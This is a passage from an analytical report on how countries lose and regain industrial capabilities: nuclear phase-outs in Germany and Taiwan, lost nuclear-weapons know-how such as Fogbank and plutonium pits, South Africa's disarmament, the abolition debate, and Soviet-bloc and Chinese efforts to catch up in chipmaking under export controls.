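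The government has not changed its policy either. In March 2026 the far-right AfD proposed a return to nuclear power, which made the idea harder for other parties to support. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, wanted new gas-fired reserve plants instead, paid for by electricity customers, according to Koch's *Pläne der Bundesregierung* (2026). In September her own specialists reportedly doubted that small modular reactors, which the nuclear industry promotes as a cheaper design, were ready for the market (ntv, *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW*, 2026).

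Other European countries no longer treat Germany's nuclear phase-out as a model. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. Spain planned to close its reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that a representative of Spain's clean energy companies said in 2024 that the country was following Germany. But in November 2026 conservative parties that support nuclear power won the Spanish general election, although the vote was mostly about other issues.

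### Taiwan's closure and its reversal

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). Its main rival, the Kuomintang (KMT), was in power when Taiwan built all six of its working reactors. The DPP won the presidency in 2016 and decided to let each reactor close when its 40-year licence ran out. It wanted Taiwan to get half its electricity from imported liquefied gas, 30% from coal and 20% from renewables by 2025.

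Taiwanese voters removed the 2025 deadline for closing nuclear plants from the law in a 2018 referendum, but the government still refused to extend any licences. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025. Renewables had fallen well short of their target by then, so Taiwan depended heavily on gas imported by sea. It can store less than two weeks' supply, and China could blockade the shipments. Meanwhile, the fabs were using more and more electricity, and TSMC alone consumes nearly a tenth of the island's supply.

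The reversal started before the closure was complete. The KMT and a smaller party won control of the legislature in 2024, and a few days before Maanshan closed, they changed the law so that reactors could run for 60 years. In another referendum in August 2025, almost three-quarters of those who voted supported restarting the plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

By 2026 the DPP government was backing away from the nuclear phase-out. Taipower, the state electricity company, submitted a restart plan in March, and the regulator finished reviewing it in September, less than a year and a half after the last reactor went offline (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026). The KMT demanded an apology from the president (Taipei Times, *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn*, 2026). War had meanwhile pushed up world fuel prices.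 By the end of August, Taipower's gas costs were more than NT$70 billion (about $2.2 billion) above prewar levels, and business groups were pressing for a faster restart (Liu, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*, 2026).

On 28 November 2026 Taiwan held another vote, on whether to abolish its "nuclear-free homeland" policy. *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026) gives the preliminary count as 7.43 million in favour and 4.56 million against. This time the yes vote easily passed the threshold of about 5 million. The parties behind the proposal had argued that the semiconductor and AI industries needed nuclear power.

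The vote does not itself repeal the phase-out provisions or authorise a restart, and the cabinet responded that it would keep expanding renewables. Maanshan could restart in 2028 at the earliest, because safety work will take at least a year and a half, according to the Times of Suriname's *Taiwan stukje dichter bij de herstart van kerncentrale*. If it restarts then, Taiwan will have been without nuclear power for about three years.

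Japan has shown that reactors can restart after a much longer pause. After Fukushima it shut down all its reactors for safety checks, but their owners maintained many of them and kept their staff. By the end of 2024 they had restarted 14, some after more than a decade. In Germany, the owners had accepted a settlement and begun dismantling their plants. The federal government did not own the plants, whereas Taiwan's government owns Taipower, which will restart Maanshan if the government tells it to.

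### Why one ban lasted

Switching to CFC substitutes changed the customers as well as the producers. Once a refrigerator factory had redesigned its compressors for a new refrigerant, it had no use for the old one, even if the ban were lifted. Foam makers were an exception because they could go back to CFC-11 with little new equipment and save money. The large violation occurred in their industry.

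Electricity customers are not locked in like this, because power from a reopened reactor works in every socket. Closing a reactor also means buying replacement fuel every year, and that cost jumped in both Germany and Taiwan when gas prices did. How long people put up with losing AI chips will depend partly on whether the chips have any comparable substitute.

Cheating threatened the CFC ban but not the nuclear closures. Someone can conceal a small plant making CFCs illegally among thousands of legal chemical plants, but nobody can secretly run a nuclear power station. Germany and Taiwan therefore had perfect compliance, and opponents of the closures had to fight them in parliament, in court or at the ballot box. A leading-edge fab is closer to a reactor in how hard it is to hide, because it is enormous, uses a great deal of power and needs constant deliveries from a few known suppliers.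 Opponents of a ban on such fabs would probably put most of their effort into changing the law.

Governments had many chances to reverse nuclear phase-outs. Germany's took 22 years from Schröder's agreement to the last closure, and one government reversed it for a few months. It survived because most parties supported it after Fukushima, and by the time opinion shifted the plants were being dismantled. Taiwan's two main parties never agreed on a phase-out, so the policy was vulnerable as soon as the DPP lost control of the legislature. Both countries could change course without needing permission from other countries or being punished by them.

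A government that left the Montreal Protocol would face trade restrictions from nearly every other country and gain very little, since its own manufacturers have already converted. Companies that sell substitutes also lobby for each new round of limits. In 2022 the US Senate, which rarely approves environmental treaties, voted 69 to 27 to ratify the amendment restricting HFCs. American chemical companies had campaigned for it because they were already selling the replacements.

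## How nuclear weapons makers lost know-how and what it took to recover it

Germany's former reactor managers asked their government to preserve nuclear know-how because they expected it to fade. Nuclear weapons makers have had the same worry for longer, and US auditors have recorded what happened when some of their know-how faded. The usual view is that such losses matter little because nobody can uninvent the bomb, since the physics is in textbooks and will stay there.

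Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, disputed this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). They accepted that written knowledge survives almost anything short of a social catastrophe. But they argued that weapons makers also depend on tacit knowledge, which survives only if experienced people pass it on to newcomers. If everyone stopped designing and building weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill might die out. A later team with the drawings and even some old weapons would still have to reinvent much of the craft, which might be no easier than inventing it the first time.

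### The evidence for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi began with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. By 1943 physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb well enough to teach it to new recruits in five lectures, and some thought the rest would be easy. The laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, guessed about six people could handle the theory. The first plan for the site provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on the job of purifying plutonium, but many worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

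The two sociologists then interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but still called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They relied on experience to judge when to trust the programs. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. According to one interviewee, the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

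The factories also depended on judgement. Specifications never covered everything, so production workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a small scratch, somebody at the laboratory had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150–200 such queries a month for each weapon system.

Designers had a motive to stress the role of judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who rely on experience need tests to gain it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the role of judgement was not denied by the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

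The last body of evidence comes from countries that repeated what others had already done. The dates are MacKenzie and Spinardi's:

| | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |

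The Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy an American bomb than the United States had taken to develop it. This was despite Stalin giving the work top priority and Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, supplying a detailed description and diagram. When the chief designer asked for 70 people for his new laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number.

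Britain had documents and also more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos and afterwards compiled a manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone, and its staff had changed the design they meant to copy. Pakistan is a more recent but less certain example. American officials say that China gave it the design of a bomb that China had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers took several years to master it.

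The years in the table are weak evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because every one of these countries also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more people and money than designing the bomb. The Soviet Union also had to do this in a country wrecked by war. The staff numbers are stronger evidence, since they show that well-informed people badly misjudged how much work remained once they had the instructions. But the first test in each of these countries seems to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill can hardly spread without the people who have it. Three of the four countries that followed the United States also moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that tacit knowledge probably matters most for the first step.

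They also concede that a later team would know the task was possible, as the first one did not, and could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work. It might also settle for a crude weapon. In their short newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that South Africa's programme took short cuts of this kind. They therefore think lost skill would only slow rearmament, giving intelligence agencies more time to notice it. Lasting disarmament would also need control of plutonium and enriched uranium, and governments that no longer wanted the weapons.

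### Fogbank

The best-known case of a weapons maker losing know-how involves a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, an American warhead carried on submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped, and later dismantled the facilities, except for a pilot plant that could produce small quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories and factories, was planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then few records of the process remained, and almost everyone who had known how to make the material had retired or left, according to *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

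The NNSA saw the danger and planned to build a new Fogbank plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute. All three precautions went wrong. The new plant was the first manufacturing building at its site in Tennessee for 30 years. The contractor underestimated the preparations and disagreed with the NNSA over safety rules, and the plant started about a year late. The pilot plant lost its funding to higher-priority programmes in 2003, and although some money came back in 2004, staff practised there less than planned. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000 because the Navy wanted the material that had been through nuclear tests and because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can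 do it again".

In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the Fogbank process, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant in Texas ready and its technicians in practice. In May 2009 an official told the Los Angeles Times that all the Fogbank issues were resolved.

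The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said, in a list of questions and answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that it had only needed to recreate the capacity to produce the material. The Center read the GAO report as evidence of terrible management rather than missing expertise. GAO did blame management, and thought the NNSA might have avoided the delay by carrying out its own plan.

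But a recipe alone would not have been enough. Los Alamos engineers later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials. Modern suppliers' material was cleaner, so the new batches came out wrong. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it or told their successors. The loss of know-how made the work difficult, and how long it stayed difficult depended on management decisions.

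The added cost was also modest. GAO reports estimates of between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion for the whole W76 programme, depending on the year and the accounting, so the Fogbank trouble added between 1% and 3% to the total. The nuclear weapons agency had money, a pilot plant and old samples to compare with new ones, and it recovered a process that had lapsed for well over a decade.

### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

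The United States has found it much harder to resume making plutonium pits, the cores of its nuclear weapons. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, began producing them in 1952, about a year after construction started, and at its busiest made more than 1,000 a year. In June 1989 FBI agents raided it over suspected environmental crimes. Production stopped later that year and never restarted. Contractors spent about $7 billion demolishing the plant and cleaning up the site, and finished in 2005.

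For a long time this hardly affected the arsenal, because the Cold War was over and the government was dismantling thousands of warheads and storing their pits. Los Alamos made about 30 new pits between 2007 and 2011 and then stopped. Congress refused to pay for a large new plant. The pressure to resume production came later, from the age of the existing pits and from plans for new warheads.

A 2014 law required at least 10 pits in the 2024 financial year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. The longer-term aim is 80 pits a year, 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to GAO's *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate* (2023). The legal deadline for reaching 80 is 2030, but by January 2023 Defense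 Daily was reporting that the NNSA expected to get there around 2036.

The estimates have not improved since. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, citing GAO figures, reports that Savannah River should now be complete in September 2035, at a cost of more than $22 billion. At Los Alamos, equipment installation fell behind, partly because staff focused until late 2024 on producing a first pit for the new W87-1 warhead, and partly because the laboratory had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle radioactive material.

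In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a congressional committee that Los Alamos had "just begun" producing pits. Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, reports that his goals are 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030. The second goal seems hard to reconcile with the construction schedule. If Savannah River is not finished until 2035, Los Alamos would have to make all 80 alone, and it has struggled to equip itself for 30.

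Nobody can give a reliable total cost. As of April 2026, the NNSA had not produced a full life-cycle cost estimate that met GAO's standards. In 2020, GAO first asked for an integrated schedule covering all the plutonium work, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) lists that recommendation as still outstanding.

Thirty-seven years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits, the United States still cannot make them in quantity. Lost know-how is only part of the reason. NNSA tends to be late whether or not it is relearning an old skill. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) covers 28 large construction projects and finds that overruns on those already under way have grown since 2023. Safety and environmental rules are also stricter than in 1952, and the cleanup of Rocky Flats shows why. Washington was in no hurry for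 much of the period, and it would move faster in a war.

A small group of experts at Los Alamos had kept working with plutonium and made a few pits, so the knowledge of how to make one survived. But the country lost the ability to make pits on an industrial scale, such as 80 a year, which takes a large trained workforce, specialised suppliers and a building that regulators will allow to operate.

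### Designers without tests

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its designers have also been losing practice. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, as saying in 2005 that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". He added that most of them could have retired the next day.

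The government spent heavily to keep the skill from disappearing. It bought the laboratories some of the world's most powerful computers and let them continue underground plutonium experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the computers and experiments helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation. Senior managers at the laboratories still say that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on their scientists' judgement.

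An earlier pause shows that designers can become overconfident in such judgement without noticing, even when they have had little time to forget what they know. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that staff came to trust their computer programs more during that time, particularly after some of the older designers had left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had severely underestimated how much ageing affected many of their weapons.

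### South Africa's six bombs

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and had already taken them apart. No other state has made its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.)

The South African government had started the programme in the 1970s, when it feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa and had few friends. It planned to hint at the bombs, or reveal them, in an emergency so that Western governments would feel obliged to step in, and it had no realistic plan to use them in battle. By the time de Klerk took office in 1989, that reasoning no longer held, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Soviet Union was in retreat. The suspected programme also stood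 in the way of normal relations with the West. Many people also believe the white government gave up the weapons because it did not want to hand them to the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. De Klerk denied this, but the timing makes the explanation hard to dismiss.

De Klerk ordered the dismantling soon after taking office. The plant that had enriched the uranium closed in February 1990. Over the following year or so, technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's atomic energy corporation. They destroyed or disabled the specialised parts, and officials shredded the design documents. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons, and did not publicly acknowledge having had any until de Klerk's speech.

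Because of that order of events, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who verify the treaty, never saw a complete bomb. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much uranium it had enriched, and compared the result with what the government declared. The first comparison left gaps, which took a lot of work with South African staff to close. The inspectors also interviewed people from the programme, examined leftover equipment and dismantling records, and watched workers make two old test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest the declaration was incomplete. It could not rule out a small discrepancy, because nobody can measure an enrichment plant's past output exactly.

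Verification worked because the government wanted it to. Officials invited inspectors to go almost anywhere they liked, which Assad's Syria never did, and the government elected in 1994 had no interest in protecting its predecessor's secrets.

The staff were harder to deal with than the hardware. Only a few hundred people had worked on South Africa's weapons at any one time. Some moved to other jobs in the state arms and nuclear industries, but those industries were shrinking, and many lost their jobs. A group of sixteen former employees demanded more severance pay and threatened to reveal what they knew, and the state went to court to stop them. Two engineers whose company had supplied the enrichment programme later helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan prepare equipment for Libya, which suggests that the skill remained available more than a decade after the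 programme ended. South Africa also kept much of its enriched uranium, under inspection, and turned down American requests to give it up.

South Africa still had the material and some of the people, so it could probably have rebuilt a bomb during the 1990s faster than it built the first. It has not tried. Its reasons for having a bomb had gone, and its governments since 1994 have actively opposed nuclear weapons.

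### Could the ability to rebuild replace the weapons?

In *The Abolition* (1984), the American journalist Jonathan Schell started from the premise that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would survive. He proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle every weapon and rely on their ability to build new ones. A reader who defended him in a letter to The New York Review of Books summarized his thesis as the claim that nuclear weapons could still deter after they ceased to exist, because countries would still know how to make them. A country considering cheating would expect its rivals to rearm too, and would gain nothing.

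Disarmament would give governments more time than ordinary deterrence does. While missiles stand ready, annihilation can be minutes away. A review in the Peace Calendar explained that disarmed nations would first have to rebuild their weapons, which might take months or even years, and governments could use that time to talk. A critical review in The New York Review of Books quoted Schell's view that the agreement would need no "world police force", only each nation's understanding that a breakdown would help nobody. The reviewer thought this left most of the practical questions unanswered.

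Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, saw the same interval as a race. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he complained that almost nobody calling for abolition had asked what would happen in a major war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but by 1945 one had invented, built and used them, and after abolition countries would not need to invent them again.

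He thought it mattered more how many weapons a government could produce, and how quickly, than whether it "has" the bomb. Switzerland, he pointed out, did not really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States had needed about five years to make its first two bombs, whereas India in 2009 might need a few weeks, or less if it kept its people and supplies ready. He also doubted that inspectors could ever be sure of finding hidden plutonium, because the amount needed for a bomb is so small. Each government would have to assume that the others had kept some, and would feel it had to do the same.

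Schelling argued that as soon as war looked likely, every former nuclear power would start rebuilding, if only because it expected the others to. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' facilities, or threaten to unless they stopped. Knowing this, governments would keep rearmament plans ready to start immediately and choose targets in advance. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. He preferred the fairly quiet relations that the existing nuclear powers had taken decades to establish.

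A simple example shows why both men cared about rebuilding time. Suppose two countries each need twelve months to build a weapon, and each would take three months to notice that the other had started. If one cheats, the other has nine months for diplomacy, sanctions or its own programme before the first weapon appears. If the second country starts rebuilding as soon as it notices, it finishes three months after the first. If rebuilding took only two months, the first country would have a weapon a month before the second noticed.

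A longer rebuild therefore gives the other side more time to react, which is what Schell wanted. But it does nothing to shorten the cheat's lead. In the example that is three months however long rebuilding takes, because it depends only on how soon the other side notices. If one country can also rebuild faster than the other, its lead grows by the difference. Even a long rebuilding time can thus be dangerous if it is unequal, and it probably would be, since countries with a large civilian nuclear industry would have kept more of the relevant skills. (A race to rebuild chip fabs would at least lack one of these dangers, because a finished fab cannot destroy its rivals.)

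Each government could also take the reasonable precaution of keeping a team in practice and some equipment in storage. If they all did, everyone's rebuilding time would shrink towards a dangerous level. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped the skill would die out, but Schell's deterrent works only if governments can rely on still having it. A treaty would have to choose between these approaches, then check that members had disbanded their teams or kept them no larger than agreed.

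Schelling's picture may be too bleak. In a reply, *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) points out that Schelling's argument depends on nuclear weapons seeming so powerful that no government in a serious crisis could resist them. Schelling himself noted that nuclear-armed states had fought about eight wars since 1945 without using them. He also raised the possibility that rivals in a crisis might agree to rearm together, to a small, inspected level. His estimate of a few weeks for India was for a country that already had a working arsenal. The American experience with pits suggests that a country that had given up its factories would need years, even if it hurried.

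Schell's later writing relies less on rebuilding. In *The Power of Abolition*, he still held that the latent ability to make nuclear weapons "can never be entirely erased", and he admitted that if Russia broke an abolition treaty, other countries could do nothing except rearm. But he put more weight on a united commitment by the great powers, and wanted disarmament to continue "below zero" weapons, ending in a law that made possession a crime against humanity.

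In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a weapons programme as one large system of materials, skills and institutions, held together partly by what the weapons mean to the country that owns them. He argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as all of these break down. The American evidence suggests that the loss of tacit knowledge contributes to this but is not decisive. Lost know-how delayed the Fogbank programme by a year and added $69 million to its cost, and it has contributed to decades of delay and many billions of dollars in spending on pits. In both cases, though, the government decided to restore the capability and began paying for it. South Africa kept uranium and experienced people, but its disarmament has lasted for more than thirty years because no later government has wanted the bombs.

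## Attempts by the Soviet bloc, China and Japan to catch up in chipmaking

The Soviet bloc, China and Japan have each spent heavily to reach a level of chipmaking that other countries already had. Western governments tried to stop the Soviet bloc and China, whereas Japan's current effort has Western help. No treaty or occupier had closed their fabs, so none of these is strictly a case of reconstitution, but they are still the most direct evidence of how long a determined state needs to gain or regain chipmaking skill.

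### Copying under the CoCom embargo

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, kept shared lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' agreement. The lists came to include advanced chips and the machines that make them. CoCom had no founding treaty and no power to impose penalties, so the embargo depended on how well each government policed its own exporters.

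The Soviet Union had capable engineers and, from the early 1960s, a town near Moscow, Zelenograd, devoted to microelectronics. At the end of that decade, its leaders dropped most of their own computer designs and chose to copy IBM's System/360, largely because so much software already existed for it. Chipmakers across the bloc also copied Western designs. They obtained a chip, opened it, photographed it layer by layer and redrew the circuit.

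Nobody can start copying a chip until the original exists, and photographs of a chip don't show the temperatures, chemicals and cleaning routines needed for a good yield. The American firm Zilog launched its Z80 processor in 1976, and East Germany was producing a copy in 1980. Intel launched the 80286 in 1982, and the East German copy didn't appear until 1989. The delay grew from four years to seven in a decade when, according to official figures, East German electronics output was growing by almost 13% a year.

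Estimates of how far the Soviet bloc lagged behind the West vary. In 1985 the US government estimated that the Soviet Union had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade, mostly by theft. That estimate appeared in a report arguing for tighter controls, so it may exaggerate what theft achieved. *Die chance genutzt* (Edwards, 2009) puts East German chip technology five to ten years behind the West when the Berlin Wall fell, even though East Germany had decided to fund semiconductor research three years before Sony began making transistors.

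### The East German megabit chip

In 1977 East Germany's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin. The leadership responded with industrial espionage and billions of marks for research. The lag threatened East Germany's exports of machine tools and other machinery, because customers were losing interest in machines with outdated electronics.

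In February 1986 East Germany's Politburo ordered the development of a one-megabit memory chip, which could hold about 35 typewritten pages. A research centre in Dresden developed it with Carl Zeiss Jena, the company whose works Soviet troops had stripped after the war. Because of the Western embargo, they also had to develop much of the production equipment. According to the German weekly Jungle World, Zeiss and a Dresden firm built equipment for the project including electron-beam writers, coating machines and ion-beam etchers. East Germany also smuggled in Western machines and had secretly bought the design of an earlier memory chip from Toshiba.

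Zeiss presented the chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader, on 12 September 1988, two years and seven months after the order. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* (2024), some of the staff had swapped the original for a similar part shortly beforehand, and one of them still has the original.

By then Toshiba had been mass-producing its megabit chip for two years and was developing a four-megabit one. East Germany could make its megabit chip only in small quantities, at about 100 times the Western cost. Commonly quoted figures are about 35,000 chips in total and a yield of around 20%. Pre-series production began in 1989, and the chip had not reached volume production when East Germany adopted the West German currency the following summer.

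East Germany was therefore only a few years behind in producing its first working chip, a real achievement for a country of 17 million people. But a laboratory needs only a few working chips to reach that milestone, and in a factory the defective chips add to the cost of every good one. Much of the extra cost also came from building everything at home. Toshiba could buy machines from firms that spread their development costs over customers around the world, while Zeiss and its partners were developing machines for a handful of East German production lines.

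The embargo was only part of the reason East Germany lagged in chipmaking. Its planned economy also produced outdated cars, although CoCom did not control cars. The billions spent on chipmaking after 1977 seem at most to have kept the gap from growing.

The engineers did good work once they had modern equipment. Siemens and the American chipmaker AMD both built fabs in Dresden in the 1990s, partly to hire them, and the region is now one of Europe's main chipmaking centres. TSMC and three European partners are building another fab there.

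### The controls on China

The Chinese foundry SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. The United States began pressing the Netherlands that year to block such sales, and ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). The Dutch government could block these sales almost alone because no other country makes the machines. CoCom had needed more than a dozen governments to agree for a similar ban.

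In October 2022 the US government went much further. It required a licence, which it would usually refuse, for American equipment going to Chinese fabs that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or the more advanced kinds of memory. It also restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It barred American citizens and residents from helping the affected fabs without a licence, so American engineers had to stop work there within days. This limited the fabs' access to tacit knowledge, which controls on equipment rarely do.

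American rules could not fully cover foreign machines, so the United States asked its allies to add their own. In 2023 Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's newest immersion DUV machines. The United States extended its own rules to some older DUV machines that October. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, more types of equipment and about 140 companies to its controls. Chinese firms stocked up between announcements, and in 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's machine sales by value.

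Since 2025 Washington has both tightened and loosened the rules on selling finished AI chips to China, but the EUV ban has remained in place. In the second half of 2026, immersion DUV was still the most advanced lithography equipment Chinese chipmakers could legally buy, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

### What SMIC makes without EUV

An immersion DUV machine can print features fine enough for a 28 nm chip in one exposure. To reach 7 nm, SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times, aligning each exposure with the last to within a few nanometres. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. A year later Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor, and in December 2025 TechInsights found that another Huawei phone had a chip made with a denser SMIC process, though still somewhat less dense than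 true 5 nm. TSMC started volume production at 7 nm in 2018 and at 5 nm in 2020, so SMIC was roughly four or five years behind.

SMIC got this far with imported machines and an experienced leader. Liang Mong-song had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then helped Samsung catch up with it. He joined SMIC in 2017, when its best process was 28 nm. In 2020 he submitted a resignation letter, though he stayed, in which he wrote that his team had gone from 28 nm to 7 nm in a little over three years and that most companies would need ten or more. This was his own account, and it described developing the process rather than running it in volume, but the TechInsights findings suggest that it was roughly accurate.

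Making chips with repeated exposures is expensive. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm production, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40%. Doubling the yield nearly halves the cost of each working chip, since a wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work. But the repeated exposures still take up machine time, and SMIC can't freely buy more machines.

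China is therefore trying to make its own lithography machines, and a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun producing immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 ChinaTechNews.com, citing The Information, reported that the first were due at SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers before the end of the year. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) calls this a step towards "limited commercial deployment". ChinaTechNews.com presents it as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had predicted in June that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

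It seems too early to conclude that China has caught up in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's lithography industry is aiming for five machines a year, while ASML can make 130. First deliveries are weak evidence of how well the machines work in a fab that runs day and night, and reaching commercial scale could still take a decade.

### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

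In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The team finished it in early 2025, about six years into a government drive for self-sufficiency in chips. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor because the team had failed to match the size of ASML's machine and built a much larger one to get more power.

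Former ASML engineers led the work, and Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China had begun recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million yuan ($420,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name when he arrived and recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. Alongside the veterans, about 100 recent graduates take lithography machines apart and reassemble them while a camera over each desk films their work, an unusually direct way to record tacit knowledge.

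The project also depends on foreign parts. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It also uses restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The project's greatest weakness is the optics, because it cannot get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. Secrecy probably slows the work too. Huawei, which coordinates much of it, keeps its teams isolated from one another, as Soviet managers did with biological weapons scientists.

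The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that outside experts do not expect a viable Chinese machine within the next decade. Both forecasts could be right, because a prototype that makes a few working chips is still a long way from a machine that a fab can use for production.

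A more recent Chinese prototype was still far too weak for volume production. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said had 90% Chinese components, and promised to have it on the market in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gives its power as 15 watts. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts before chipmakers would use them in volume. Because the coating on a wafer needs a fixed dose of light, the 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to deliver it. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean professor who specialises in EUV, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Another Korean professor pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

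### How long ASML needed

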